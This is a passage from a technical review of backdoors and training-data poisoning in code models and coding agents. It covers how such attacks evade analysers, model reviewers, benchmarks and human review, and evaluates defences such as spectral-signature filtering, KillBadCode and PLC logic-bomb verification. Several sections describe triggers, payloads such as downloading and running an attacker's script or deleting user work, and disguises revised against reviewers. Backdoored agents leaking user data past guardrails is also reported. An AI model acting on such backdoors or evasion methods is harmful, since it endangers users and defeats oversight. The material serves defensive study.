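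An attack that gets past one analyser may be easy for another to catch. Tran and colleagues report that *Poison with Style*, the attack that uses a formatting style as its trigger, stands up well to CodeShield, a tool for scanning generated code. But they used CodeQL both to choose their vulnerable training code and to count their successes, so CodeQL flags every insecure program behind their 95% figure. A developer who ran CodeQL on the model's suggestions would get a warning.

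### Language models as reviewers

A language model doesn't rely on a fixed list of rules, so it might detect a flaw in an unfamiliar form. GPT-4 detected the insecure code from all three older attacks, and the code had to be changed much more to evade it than to evade the analysers. But GPT-4 still missed the revised code in 129 of 150 tests across the 15 flaws.

The disguises also worked on models not used to make them. Yan, Wang and colleagues tested two other models on 30 flaws they had revised to get past GPT-4. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 found one, and Gemini Advanced found five.

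GPT-4 flagged 5 of the 30 programs, but for other reasons. Two had additional weaknesses from the start, and in the other three it flagged operations that the revision had introduced. Someone cleaning a dataset could still remove all five by discarding every flagged program, whatever the reason for the flag.

Such a collector would also throw out harmless code, because the operations that GPT-4 flagged are common in harmless programs. The researchers collected 20 harmless snippets that used one of these operations, and GPT-4 labelled all 20 vulnerable. It was also wrong about 13 of 20 harmless snippets that used a second operation. So GPT-4 was partly reacting to how the code looked, which is a different form of the analysers' weakness.

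These models are now old, and current ones are far better at programming, so the 2024 miss rates shouldn't be quoted as if they applied today. Whether the general finding still holds is an open question, and the 2026 evidence, which comes from related tasks, isn't reassuring. Deshpande and colleagues found that models struggled to spot cheating by coding agents, and Agarwal and colleagues found that a model approved some of its own faulty specifications. *Malice in Agentland* (2026) tested four guardrail models, which screen what another model does, on agents with a backdoor. The agents leaked users' confidential information more than 80% of the time, and the guardrails failed to detect or prevent it.

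None of these tests used insecure code that an attacker had disguised to get past the reviewer. The closest recent evidence is probably Anthropic's finding that harmful training data eventually passed a screen after being repeatedly revised against it.

A stronger reviewer would probably catch many of CodeBreaker's old samples, but an attacker can run CodeBreaker again with a stronger model revising the code. Collectors have an advantage with files they have already downloaded, because they can scan them again whenever a better reviewer comes out and the attacker can no longer improve them.

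### Test benches for chip designs

Chip designers describe circuits in languages such as Verilog. They check a design with a test bench, a program that feeds inputs to a simulation of the circuit and compares its outputs with the right answers. In *RTL-Breaker*, Mankali, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to write Verilog, poisoning 4% to 5% of the training samples for the designs they attacked.

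One of the designs was a circuit that adds two 4-bit numbers. Without the trigger, the model wrote a carry look-ahead adder, which works out all the carries directly from the inputs. When the request contained the trigger, an ordinary word, the model wrote a ripple-carry adder. As in addition by hand, each column has to wait for the carry from the one before, so the delay grows with the number of bits.

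Both designs compute the same sum, so a test bench finds no errors in the slower one, a ripple-carry adder, even if it tries all 256 possible pairs of 4-bit inputs. A verifier with a complete specification of addition would also accept it. The slower design might break a speed requirement, but engineers check speed separately, and that check flags the adder only if it is too slow for the rest of the chip.

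In the paper's example, the clean model's fast adder, as printed, uses the carries one place too far to the left, so it computes 1 + 1 as 4. A test bench would reject it and accept the slow adder from the backdoored model.

This payload is mild and close to behaviour-preserving poison, since the circuit's outputs are all correct. The other payloads are more like the altered limiting function g. One is a memory that returns a fixed wrong value at one of its 256 addresses. Another is an arbiter (a circuit that decides which of several components may use a shared resource) that makes a fixed choice for one of 16 request patterns. Test benches can catch faults like these by trying every address or request pattern, at least in circuits this small.

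On VerilogEval, a standard benchmark for models that write Verilog, the backdoored model scored 0.97 times as high as the clean one. Mankali and colleagues argue from this that the benchmark couldn't detect the arbiter's payload, but the ratio shows only that the model's general ability to write Verilog survived the poisoning. It isn't a test of the faulty arbiter, which a decent test bench might well reject.

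They also found that deleting all comments from the training code makes the fine-tuned model worse. This is the obvious remedy for one of their backdoors, which relied on comments, and a collector might also use it to stop Covert. But a model fine-tuned with comments had a first-attempt pass rate 1.62 times that of a model fine-tuned without them. Comments explain in plain words what the code is for, so a model that writes code from plain requests probably learns a good deal from them. The loss might be smaller for a language like Python, where there is much more code to learn from.

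### What an average score leaves out

Benchmarks test the trained model directly, which sounds like a way around the problems of checking its data. Suppose a share q of a benchmark's tasks contain the trigger. If the model solves a share a of the tasks without the trigger and a share b of those with it, its score is

(1 − q)a + qb.

If no task contains the trigger, q is 0 and the score is a, whatever the value of b. A model that misbehaves whenever the trigger appears can therefore get the same score as one that never does. If one task in 1,000 contained the trigger, the backdoor could lower the score by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is less than the 0.6 points that a single task is worth on HumanEval, a popular set of 164 Python problems.

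Adding the trigger to more tasks may not help either, because benchmark tests usually check whether the code works, and insecure code often does. A page template with the unsafe call still displays the page, so b can be as high as a. To measure a backdoor, the tester needs tasks that contain the trigger and a check that recognises the payload.

A benchmark can pick up damage that the poisoning does to a model's ordinary ability, because that lowers a. With CodeBreaker there was hardly any. After one pass through the data, its models had a perplexity of 2.87 on ordinary Python files, against 2.90 for a model with clean fine-tuning. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

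*Poison with Style* reports larger losses in its results than in its abstract, which gives a loss of under 5% on HumanEval and on MBPP, another set of Python problems. The score of the model with the input-validation flaw fell from 85.4% to 80.0% on HumanEval and from 90.5% to 83.6% on MBPP. Tran and colleagues also poisoned a model to write code open to SQL injection, an attack on databases, and its HumanEval score fell to 73.8%.

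A user who compared the model with the original could notice a drop of 5.4 points on HumanEval, which is about nine problems. They would have little reason to suspect a backdoor, though, because fine-tuning on clean data can lower scores as much. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which small coding models lost about five points on agent tasks after such fine-tuning.

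The 95% success rate in *Poison with Style* also depends on the test programs, which a language model generated for the experiment. On real programs that did the relevant kind of work, the poisoned model wrote vulnerable code in 91% of triggered cases, and on real programs chosen at random, it did so in 47%. For SQL injection, the three rates were 67%, 35% and 1%, in the same order. A low rate on random programs is expected because many programs never use a database, but it means that a tester who tries random programs could have the right trigger and still see very little vulnerable code.

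### Backdoored agents with good scores

A coding agent runs commands and edits files on the user's computer, so the payload can be an action, such as deleting the user's work. Syros and colleagues put backdoors that trigger such actions into two small open models from the Qwen3.5 family. The poisoned fine-tuning lowered the models' scores, so the researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for solving them. They tested the models on TerminalBench-Lite, a set of tasks for agents working in a terminal, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from GitHub projects.

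| Model | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, original | 31.0 | 42.9 | – |
| After poisoned fine-tuning | 24.1 | 38.1 | 94.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 35.6 | 40.9 | 96.2% |
| 9 billion parameters, original | 40.9 | 54.3 | – |
| After poisoned fine-tuning | 35.8 | 47.4 | 84.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 36.5 | 47.3 | 83.8% |

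The smaller model scored higher than the original on TerminalBench-Lite and nearly as high on the other benchmark, and it still had the backdoor. A user choosing between the two by their TerminalBench-Lite scores would pick the backdoored one. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the original model didn't get the extra training, but users look at the scores without adjusting for that.

The larger model barely recovered. The paper attributes much of its remaining loss to tasks that timed out. With those tasks excluded, its SWE-bench Verified score is 57.9, compared with 59.2 for the original model, but timeouts are still failures for someone using the model.

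This attack is a much bigger worry for people who download models than for people who collect data. It never worked on unfamiliar projects when there were at most 10% as many poisoned samples as clean ones, and the results in the table come from a rate of 50%. The researchers also added a trigger-free counterpart for each poisoned sample, so poison made up a quarter of the final training set. An outsider would find it very hard to get that much poison into somebody else's dataset, but someone who trains and publishes a model can use whatever data they like. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft security report that shares three authors with *Kerkoporta*, warns that poisoned datasets and poisoned models can both let an attacker run code on a user's machine.

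The backdoor did leave a visible trace in the reasoning these models write out before they act, because the poisoned samples included reasoning that acknowledged the trigger. When the researchers left that reasoning out of the samples, the backdoor's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell to 1% for the smaller model and zero for the larger one. Anyone who reads the agent's reasoning, or searches it with software, might therefore notice a backdoor that no benchmark score would show. Syros and colleagues note that larger models may not need the acknowledgement.

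A trigger can also be a whole area of work. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by a researcher at the security company AISLE, describes models trained to tamper with changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. All their kernel changes contained the payload, but the models behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried. Training each model took between 14 minutes and a few hours on a single graphics processor. A benchmark could reveal this backdoor only if it included kernel tasks and somebody inspected the changes for more than whether they worked.

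### A backdoor planted in pretraining

An outsider who can only post on the internet has a harder job, because the developer controls the later stages of training, which might remove whatever the model learned in pretraining. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which up to 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to train the models as agents that work in a terminal.

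The most effective poison consisted of ordinary-looking technical documents, such as a note about a software change, which stated that a certain situation calls for a certain command. The command downloads and runs a script from the attacker's web address. The usual code checks are of little use on these documents, which are mostly prose and contain no program to test or specification to verify. However, they must all include the attacker's address, so someone collecting training data could find them by noticing the same unfamiliar link in thousands of documents.

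After all the clean training, the 4-billion-parameter model had a success rate of 92.7%. This figure needs some care. The researchers gave the agent about 1,000 requests containing the trigger, tried each one 32 times, and counted a request as a success if the agent produced the command at least once. If the agent produces the command with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one success is

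1 − (1 − p)³².

A 92.7% rate of running the command at least once in 32 tries is compatible with an average single-try rate anywhere from about 8% to 93%. If every request were equally likely to set off the backdoor, a single-try rate of about 8%, or one in 13, would produce this result. At the other extreme, the agent might always run the command for 93% of the requests and never for the rest.

Hu and colleagues defend this way of counting by arguing that an agent meets the trigger many times, with many users, and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The count is a reasonable measure for an attacker who would accept any victim, but it is much less useful for judging the risk to a user who meets the trigger once.

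The rate depended heavily on the trigger. The 92.7% rate is for file paths containing a particular company's name, which would turn up naturally on that company's computers. The rate fell to 10.5% with a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to place where the agent will read it. By the same arithmetic, the single-try rate for that trigger could be as low as 0.35%.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. Averaged over general benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% after pretraining, and the clean one scored 58.3%. After the remaining training, the poisoned models started with the right command in 67.2% of ordinary terminal tasks, against 64.6% for the clean model. The poisoned models never produced the attacker's command on those tasks. Clean models never produced it even with the trigger present, so the poison must be responsible for it.

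Testing the model early wouldn't have helped much either, even if the tester knew the trigger. The attack's success rate was low straight after pretraining, because the model hadn't yet learned to act as an agent. The rate reached 92.0% at the stage where the developer's own clean data taught the model to carry out commands, and it barely changed over the next two stages.

This attack is more worrying if it needs little poison. In this experiment 0.1% came to 100 million tokens, which is a lot for an outsider to write and get into a training collection, although a language model can do the writing. The largest model still sometimes ran the command at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is about as much text as a few long novels. Larger models were also easier to attack, with success rates of 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% for the three sizes. All three models are tiny by current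 standards, and three results are weak evidence of a trend, but they suggest that making models bigger won't protect them from this kind of poison.

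## How well human reviewers spot poisoned code

A person reading a program may notice something odd even if it compiles, passes its tests and breaks none of an analyser's rules. Researchers have tested this in two ways. Some told people that part of the code was poisoned and asked them to find it. Others gave programmers a coding assistant that suggested insecure code, without warning them, and checked whether that code ended up in their programs.

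### Searching for poison after a warning

Sun and colleagues tested whether six computer science undergraduates could spot BadCode, their attack that alters a single name, and the attacks they compared it with. For each attack, the students labelled 100 code snippets as clean or poisoned, and 25 of the snippets were poisoned. The students knew nothing about backdoors beforehand, so the researchers taught three of them about backdoors in image recognition and the other three about backdoors in ordinary text. A majority vote within each group decided each label.

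The results are F1 scores, which combine two quantities. Precision, P, is the share of flagged snippets that really are poisoned. Recall, R, is the share of poisoned snippets that the reviewers flag. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

which is 1 for a perfect reviewer and low if either P or R is low.

When the attack inserted dead code, the group taught with text caught all 25 poisoned snippets and wrongly flagged about one clean snippet, for an F1 score of 0.98. When the attack altered names, the same group caught only 10 of the 25 and wrongly flagged between 8 and 11 clean snippets. Its F1 score was 0.46 when every poisoned name had the same addition and 0.43 when the additions varied.

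A reviewer who flagged all 100 snippets would have a precision of 0.25, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.40. The scores for altered names are about as good as that. The students weren't purely guessing, though, because 38% to 55% of the snippets they flagged were poisoned, compared with 25% of the whole set.

The dead code was easy to spot. It consisted of several lines of logging code, including a loop that never ran, and some of the functions containing it were otherwise only a line or two long. A single false condition in a long function might be much harder to spot.

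Ye and colleagues ran a similar study with 20 people who had computer science backgrounds, in two groups of ten. Each person reviewed 450 examples, covering three older triggers and six of the rare coding patterns that their own attack uses. These are the F1 scores from both studies:

| Study | Trigger | Group taught with images | Group taught with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Dead code | 0.87 | 0.98 |
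| Sun and colleagues | Altered name, same addition | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Sun and colleagues | Altered name, varied additions | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Ye and colleagues | Dead code | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Ye and colleagues | Afraidoor's altered names | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Ye and colleagues | Simple altered names | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Ye and colleagues | Rare patterns | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The paper says 25% of the 50 examples for each trigger ("10 examples") were poisoned, but 10 is 20% of 50. The detection rates fit 12 poisoned examples better, since 92%, for instance, is 11 out of 12. If 12 were poisoned, the groups flagged about 13 or 14 examples for every kind of trigger, however hard it was to see. They may have known roughly how many to look for, which someone reviewing real data wouldn't.

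The two groups in Ye and colleagues' study caught 58% and 75% of the Afraidoor samples, although Yang and colleagues, who designed Afraidoor, had concluded from their own user study that people couldn't tell its samples from normal ones. Both groups also found Afraidoor's samples easier to spot than simple altered names, perhaps because names chosen to influence a model don't always suit the code. Ye and colleagues were comparing Afraidoor with their own attack, so their ranking also needs confirmation from researchers who don't have a competing attack.

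*SABER* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the lowest detection rate, 3.17% for its own attack. Three graduate students who knew Python and had just learned about data poisoning judged samples from SABER and from two older attacks on ordinary text. The older attacks add a nonsense word, once or three times, and the students caught 85.71% and 100% of their samples. SABER's trigger is a common way of emphasising a word. Two students each caught about one SABER sample in 21, and the third caught none.

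This figure is weak evidence of how well people review code, because the students judged descriptions of programming tasks, not programs. SABER's harm is in the output paired with the description, a list of reasoning steps in which one comparison is reversed. Somebody who checked the steps against the description would have a much better chance of finding the error.

The paper doesn't mention any clean samples, so there is no false-alarm rate, and a student who marked everything as poisoned would have scored 100%. Each set also contained all three poisoned versions of the same description, so the SABER version may have looked like the clean original next to the two versions with nonsense words.

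### When one sample in a thousand is poisoned

Far less than a quarter of a real training set would be poisoned, which makes the reviewer's job much harder. Suppose the group that scored 0.98 on dead code reviewed 100,000 functions, 100 of them poisoned, and made mistakes at the same rate. It would catch all 100 but also flag about 1,330 clean functions, lowering its F1 score to 0.13. If the poisoned functions had altered names instead of dead code, it would catch 40 of them and flag about 10,700 clean ones, for a score below 0.01.

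These estimates are rough because the false-alarm rates come from only 75 clean snippets. A collector with plenty of data could discard everything the reviewers flagged, but with altered names, this would only cut the poison's share from 0.1% to about 0.07%.

Whether people could review every example depends on the size of the dataset. At 30 seconds per example, one person could review the 1,300 examples that the Siemens researchers used for fine-tuning in about 11 hours. At the same rate, the 43.9 billion files in *The Stack v3* would take one person about 180,000 years of full-time work. None of these experiments tested how well people review code after weeks of doing it.

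Reading a random sample is more realistic than reading every file. If 0.1% of a collection is poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 files has a 63% chance of including at least one poisoned file. A reviewer who recognises 40% of poisoned files has a 33% chance of catching at least one, but would also wrongly flag about a hundred clean files. Confirming one poisoned file could still be very valuable, because it might lead the collector to the others.

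### Programmers who got no warning

The CodeBreaker experiments included a study of ten programmers with an average of 5.7 years' experience, six of whom had worked or studied in security. Yan and colleagues didn't tell them that the coding assistant was poisoned. In the first task, a small web application, the assistant offered two insecure pieces of code. Nine programmers accepted at least one of them unchanged. The tenth made small changes, mainly out of a general dislike of the quality of AI-written code. All ten finished programs contained both flaws.

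The programmers then did a second task, a chat server, with a clean model. They showed no significant difference in how readily they accepted the two models' code, but with ten people only a very large difference would have shown up. Everyone used the poisoned model first and on a different task, which could also have affected the comparison. The study also doesn't show how many of these programmers would have written the same flaws without help.

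*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh et al., 2023) compared three groups of professional developers, 30 people in total from three companies. One group had a poisoned tool that wrote code from a plain-language request, another had a poisoned tool that completed lines as they typed, and the third had no AI tool but could search the web. None of the developers knew the tools were poisoned. The table gives the share of each group whose finished code had each flaw and, in brackets, the share who took the flaw from the tool's suggestion.

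| Flaw | Code-writing tool | Line-completing tool | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| Database query open to SQL injection | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
| System command open to injection | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

In the database task, nine of the ten developers with the code-writing tool accepted its insecure query, but nine of the ten without a tool also wrote an insecure query, so the high rate is not good evidence that the attack worked. The other flaws were far more common with the tool than without one.

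Even those differences don't measure the effect of poisoning alone, because no group used a clean AI tool. Oh and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people with an ordinary AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one. Some of those differences could therefore come from using any AI assistant, poisoned or not.

The insecure suggestions in this study were undisguised, well-known mistakes. CodeBreaker's disguises helped its code get past analysers, but the code might have got past programmers without them. Most users of the code-writing tool skimmed the suggestion and checked that it worked, and 89 of the 90 programs in the study did work. The 12 security specialists among the 30 developers were not clearly better at avoiding the flaws. One of them explained, "I don't have time to ensure the secure coding."

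In both studies, people did short, artificial tasks with nothing at stake, and no colleague or scanner checked their work, as one might at a company. The studies show that a programmer in a hurry is a weak final check on code from a backdoored model, but they don't measure how well a careful reviewer would spot poisoned code in training data.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

The best-known recent failure of code review involved XZ Utils, a compression program that comes with most versions of Linux. In early 2024 someone using the name Jia Tan, who had spent over two years gaining the trust of the project's maintainer, released a version with a backdoor. The backdoor let the holder of a secret key run commands on an affected computer through SSH, the standard system for remote logins.

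The code built successfully, and some Linux distributions accepted it, mostly into pre-release versions. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) explained that reading the project's repository didn't help because most of the malicious code was in compressed files that looked like test data. A script that put it to use was only in the release archives, which distributors download separately. Tests of the login system were also unlikely to expose the backdoor, since testers didn't have the attacker's key. The altered limiting function g is hard to test for the same reason.

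The first backdoored version came out in late February and the second on 9 March. Andres Freund (2024), a Microsoft developer, disclosed the backdoor on 29 March, about five weeks after the first release, in a message titled *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. He had noticed SSH logins using a lot of processor time. In his test, a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 seconds without it.

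One quality check, a tool called Valgrind that finds memory errors, detected a real fault in the first version, but nobody recognised it as a sign of an attack. The attacker responded with supposed fixes and an adjusted backdoor in the second version. The Valgrind errors were among the symptoms that puzzled Freund, but he writes that he investigated because of the slowness.

Poisoned training data would give an investigator less to notice than the XZ backdoor did, because training doesn't run the code, so a poisoned sample can't slow anything down. It is also easier to plant, because an attacker can publish a new repository without first gaining a maintainer's trust. The XZ backdoor would have worked poorly as poisoned training data, since a collector who copied only the text files from the XZ repository would have missed both the script and the compressed files.

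### Poisoned code data outside the laboratory

Researchers made all the poisoned datasets in the experiments described so far, so as of late 2026 those experiments leave open whether attackers have poisoned a dataset in real use. XZ and the malware repositories with fake stars show that people plant malicious code in public code, but neither is a case of poisoned training data.

Even a thorough search that found no reports might not settle it. Let p be the chance you would give, before searching, that at least one real case exists, and d the chance that someone would have noticed and reported it. If you then find no reports, the chance that a case exists becomes

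p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a piece of code is poisoned before anyone reviews it. If reviewers would report poisoned code 90% of the time, a review that reports nothing lowers that chance to 9%. If they would report it only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to 47%.

Poisoning attacks would probably seldom be reported, because insecure code from a backdoored model can easily pass for an ordinary mistake. Oh and colleagues cite a test of GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, in which about 40% of 1,689 programs were vulnerable even though the testers had not poisoned the model. They also asked their survey participants, mostly students, about poisoning attacks, and 91.9% of those who replied were unfamiliar with them. A company that found poison in its own training data might also decide not to disclose it.

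## Tests of defences that look for the backdoor itself

Poisoned code is often good code, so it can pass quality checks such as compilation, test suites and human review. Other defences look for signs of the attack itself. Some search a program for logic that stays inactive until a condition is met, and others search a dataset or trained model for traces of a trigger or payload. Each method relies on an assumption about how the attack works, so an attack that violates the assumption may go undetected.

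### Proving that a controller has no logic bomb

A logic bomb in a programmable logic controller (PLC) might stay inactive until a sensor gives a particular reading or a certain number of scans have passed. The Stuxnet worm, which sabotaged centrifuges, added logic to their controllers that did nothing until the process reached a precise state.

*Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs Using ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) treats the search for such code as a verification problem. Its method, ESBMC-LLB, checks programs before they reach the plant. It mainly handles ladder diagrams, a graphical PLC language that looks like a circuit drawing.

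A bomb has to do some harm when it goes off, so the tool checks whether the program can ever violate properties that rule out such harm. A watchdog property requires every loop to finish within a set number of repetitions, which catches bombs that freeze the controller. User-supplied safety properties forbid dangerous outputs, such as two conflicting motors running at once.

To find a bomb, the tool looks for a run of one scan that breaks a property, then a run of two scans, and so on. The inputs can take any value in each scan. If the solver finds such a run, it returns the inputs, called a counterexample. These inputs include the condition that sets off the bomb, so the defender learns the trigger without knowing anything about it beforehand.

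No number of failed searches proves that a bomb is absent, because it might go off one scan later. For that the tool uses k-induction, which has two parts:

1. The property holds in the first k states of every run that begins when the controller starts.
2. Whenever the property holds in k consecutive states, it also holds in the next one.

Part 2 extends the result of part 1 to each later state in turn, for as long as the controller runs. With k = 1, this is ordinary mathematical induction.

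Part 2 can fail even for a safe program. Suppose a counter starts at 0, goes up by 2 in each scan and returns to 0 after reaching 10, so it never equals 7. With k = 1, part 2 has to hold for every state in which the counter isn't 7, including 5, and 5 leads to 7. The real counter never reaches 5, but proving that requires an extra fact, such as that the counter is always even. Without such a fact, the tool may report that it can't decide.

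Dantas and colleagues tested the tool on a public dataset of 30 programs with bombs and 30 without. It found all 30 bombs and recovered every trigger. It proved 29 of the other programs safe, and its result for the last one was inconclusive.

The verifier it builds on would have missed all the bombs because it skipped the bodies of function blocks, the reusable components that contained the malicious logic. After translation, the solver received essentially the same input for a malicious program as for its benign counterpart. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) write in *ESBMC-PLC*, about a related verifier, that a verdict reached through a translation "is only as good as that translation".

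All 30 bombs froze the controller, so the watchdog property was enough to catch them without any knowledge of the plant. Catching a bomb that changes the outputs requires a property that forbids the change. The tool caught an example that switched on two conflicting devices because it had a rule against that. Dantas and colleagues say that a payload is out of scope if it always finishes and breaks no stated property. Logic that ran a pump slightly too fast would pass unless somebody had written a property about the pump's speed, which is another example of the specification gap.

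The four sets of programs in these tests do not include STBack's samples. The underlying verifier also accepts Structured Text, so running it on those samples looks feasible. The result would depend largely on which properties the tester wrote.

Disguising the trigger gives an attacker little protection against this tool. The researchers hid one bomb's trigger in four ways, and the tool found it every time. A simple detector that looks for suspicious comparisons found only the undisguised version, but the researchers wrote that detector themselves as a stand-in for a rival tool.

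Difficult arithmetic is a much bigger problem. The tool found 149 of the 150 bombs in an outside benchmark of programs modelled on a water-treatment plant. It found only 73 in a later version of the benchmark, which includes loops that multiply a variable by itself, because the solver ran out of time. Both results come from a looser mode that approximates whatever it can't translate and so gives weaker guarantees. The strict mode found 75 bombs in the first version and none in the second.

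An attacker who can run the tool could deliberately use such arithmetic. A timeout is visible, though, so a plant can refuse any program the tool fails to clear.

Dantas and colleagues also suggest checking that a suspect program's outputs match those of a trusted earlier version in every scan. This would catch changes that no property covers, but they leave it for future work. It wouldn't help with newly generated code, which has no earlier version.

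### Outliers inside a model

Behaviour-preserving poison gives a verifier nothing to find, so filters for it look for statistical traces of the trigger. The best known, spectral signatures, comes from image recognition, and Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi adapted it to code. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, set out the steps:

1. Train a model on the suspect data.
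2. Run each sample xⱼ through the model and record its representation R(xⱼ), a list of numbers that the model computes on the way to its answer.
3. Subtract the average representation R̄ from each one.
4. Find the direction v in which the results vary most. This is the top eigenvector of their covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together.
5. Give each sample the outlier score τⱼ = ((R(xⱼ) − R̄) · v)².
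6. Remove the samples with the highest scores, usually 1.5 times as many as the expected number of poisoned samples.

The method relies on the trigger pushing all the poisoned samples in roughly the same direction. Suppose a share ε of the samples is poisoned, the trigger shifts their average representation by a vector δ, and the samples otherwise vary in the same way as clean ones, with covariance Σ. The covariance of the whole dataset is then

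Σ + ε(1 − ε) δδᵀ.

The trigger therefore adds ε(1 − ε)‖δ‖² to the variance in its own direction. If that is large enough, v points along δ and the poisoned samples get the highest scores.

When very few samples are poisoned, v is more likely to reflect an ordinary difference between programs, such as their length. In the simplest case, clean samples don't vary at all in the trigger's direction. For v to reflect the trigger in that case, the shift must be about 10 times the standard deviation in the direction where clean samples vary most if 1% of samples are poisoned, and more than 120 times if 20 in 300,000 are.

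*Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the defence at rates this low. The researchers trained models to describe Java functions in words. The trigger was one added line, either dead code or a comment, and the payload was a fixed false description. Their abstract reports that 20 poisoned samples among 454,451, or 0.004%, implanted a backdoor and that the common defence removed none of those samples.

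The test of spectral signatures in the body of the paper used 20 poisoned samples among 300,000. CodeT5 gave the false description for 82.9% of functions with the simplest trigger. A clean model would almost never write that exact sentence, so the poison accounts for nearly all of that rate. The defence removed none of the 20 samples. It also removed none of 8 poisoned samples among 10,000, even though those 8 were enough to produce success rates above 90% with CodeT5+.

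The defence failed partly because it could remove so few samples. With the usual factor of 1.5, it discards 30 samples from a dataset of 300,000 and 12 from a dataset of 10,000. In the test, no poisoned sample had one of the very highest scores, but some may still have ranked fairly high. A collector with data to spare could remove far more than 30 samples, but would have to guess how many because nobody knows the poisoning rate of a real dataset.

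Twenty samples don't always work this well. With CodeT5+, they gave a success rate of 61.1% for the simplest trigger and 10.3% for one whose wording varied. Batch size also affects the success rate. At a poisoning rate of 0.05%, the simplest trigger worked over 30% of the time on CodeT5 when training updated the weights after every sample, but it never worked when each update used a larger batch. Larger batches may therefore be an easy precaution.

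### Better settings for the same filter

Le and colleagues tested whether spectral signatures would work better with different settings. They ran nine attacks on a model that describes Python functions, combining three kinds of trigger with poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Against each attack, they tried 28 versions of the defence, each of which removed 10% or 15% of the data. They then retrained the model on the remaining data and measured how often the attack still worked.

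Some of the improvements were very large. When the trigger was dead code that varied from sample to sample and the poisoning rate was 5%, the attack's success rate was 100% with the usual settings and 4.29% with the best settings. At a poisoning rate of 10%, however, the best settings left it at 99.02%.

The paper says that the usual settings fell short in six of the nine cases, by an average of 41.67 points. Its results show a difference in success rate in only five of those six, because in the other the attack failed completely with either choice of settings.

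No version worked best against every attack. At a poisoning rate of 1%, versions that used at least ten top directions cut the average attack success rate to 10.8%, compared with 97.8% for versions that used three or fewer. This fits the covariance formula, since a weak trigger's direction may be among the top ten or fifty without being the top one. At 5% and 10%, versions with fewer directions did slightly better, but by less than the margin of error.

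The researchers picked the settings after seeing which ones worked, so the best results are an upper limit on what a defender could expect. When they tried improved settings on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1% of the data poisoned, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 50% for varying dead code and stayed at 100% for fixed dead code.

The study also found that a common measure of a filter, the share of the poison it removes, is a poor guide to whether the attack still works. Its rank correlation with the filter's success was 0.31, compared with 0.76 for the share of the remaining data that is clean. For example, if a dataset is 10% poisoned and a filter removes 80% of the poison, the poisoning rate is still about 2%, and every attack in the study had a 100% success rate at 1%.

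### Tokens that make code harder to predict

KillBadCode, the filter that removed only 41% of FunPoison's samples, needs about 2,000 clean programs but no model trained on the suspect data. *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that people write very repetitive code, so even a simple statistical model can predict much of it. A trigger breaks the usual patterns, so deleting one of its tokens should make the program easier to predict.

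The researchers train a 4-gram model, which predicts each token from the three before it, on the clean programs. For each program s in the suspect data, they compute the model's average prediction loss e(s), then delete one token at a time and compute the loss again. The total for a token t is

Δ(t) = Σ max(0, e(s) − e(s without t)),

where the sum runs over every place in the dataset where t occurs. KillBadCode treats the ten tokens with the highest totals as possible triggers and discards every sample that contains one.

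Summing over the whole dataset matters because, in a single program, a harmless but unusual name can look stranger than the trigger. Most unusual names occur in few programs, but the trigger occurs in every poisoned sample, so its total grows with each one.

A more powerful language model does worse here. In one test, the 4-gram version and a version using CodeLlama both caught all the poisoned samples, but the 4-gram version flagged 3.81% of the clean samples and the CodeLlama version flagged 92.87%. Sun and colleagues explain that a large model uses the rest of the program to make its predictions, so one odd token has little effect on them.

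In the main tests, KillBadCode caught every poisoned sample in all 20 combinations of four tasks and five kinds of trigger, with 1% of the data poisoned. The paper's abstract gives an average false-alarm rate of 8.30%, but the 20 individual results average 6.8%. At 6.8%, filtering a dataset of 100,000 samples, 1,000 of them poisoned, would remove all the poisoned samples and about 6,700 clean ones. For code repair, filtering cut the attack's average success rate from 100% to 3.82%.

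The researchers also tested two attacks that use more natural-looking triggers to evade the filter. KillBadCode still caught 96% of the samples from one and 95% from the other. Using a very common token as the trigger kept the code natural, but the model barely learned the backdoor. Ye and colleagues' attack also failed when it used common patterns.

The filter did well in these tests, but it depends on the poisoned samples sharing a few tokens. The tests don't include Afraidoor, which gives every sample different names. The filter also isn't designed to find triggers in comments. Its performance depends heavily on the tokeniser, the program that splits code into tokens. Switching from CodeLlama's tokeniser to CodeBERT's cut the share of poisoned samples caught in defect detection from 100% to 8%.

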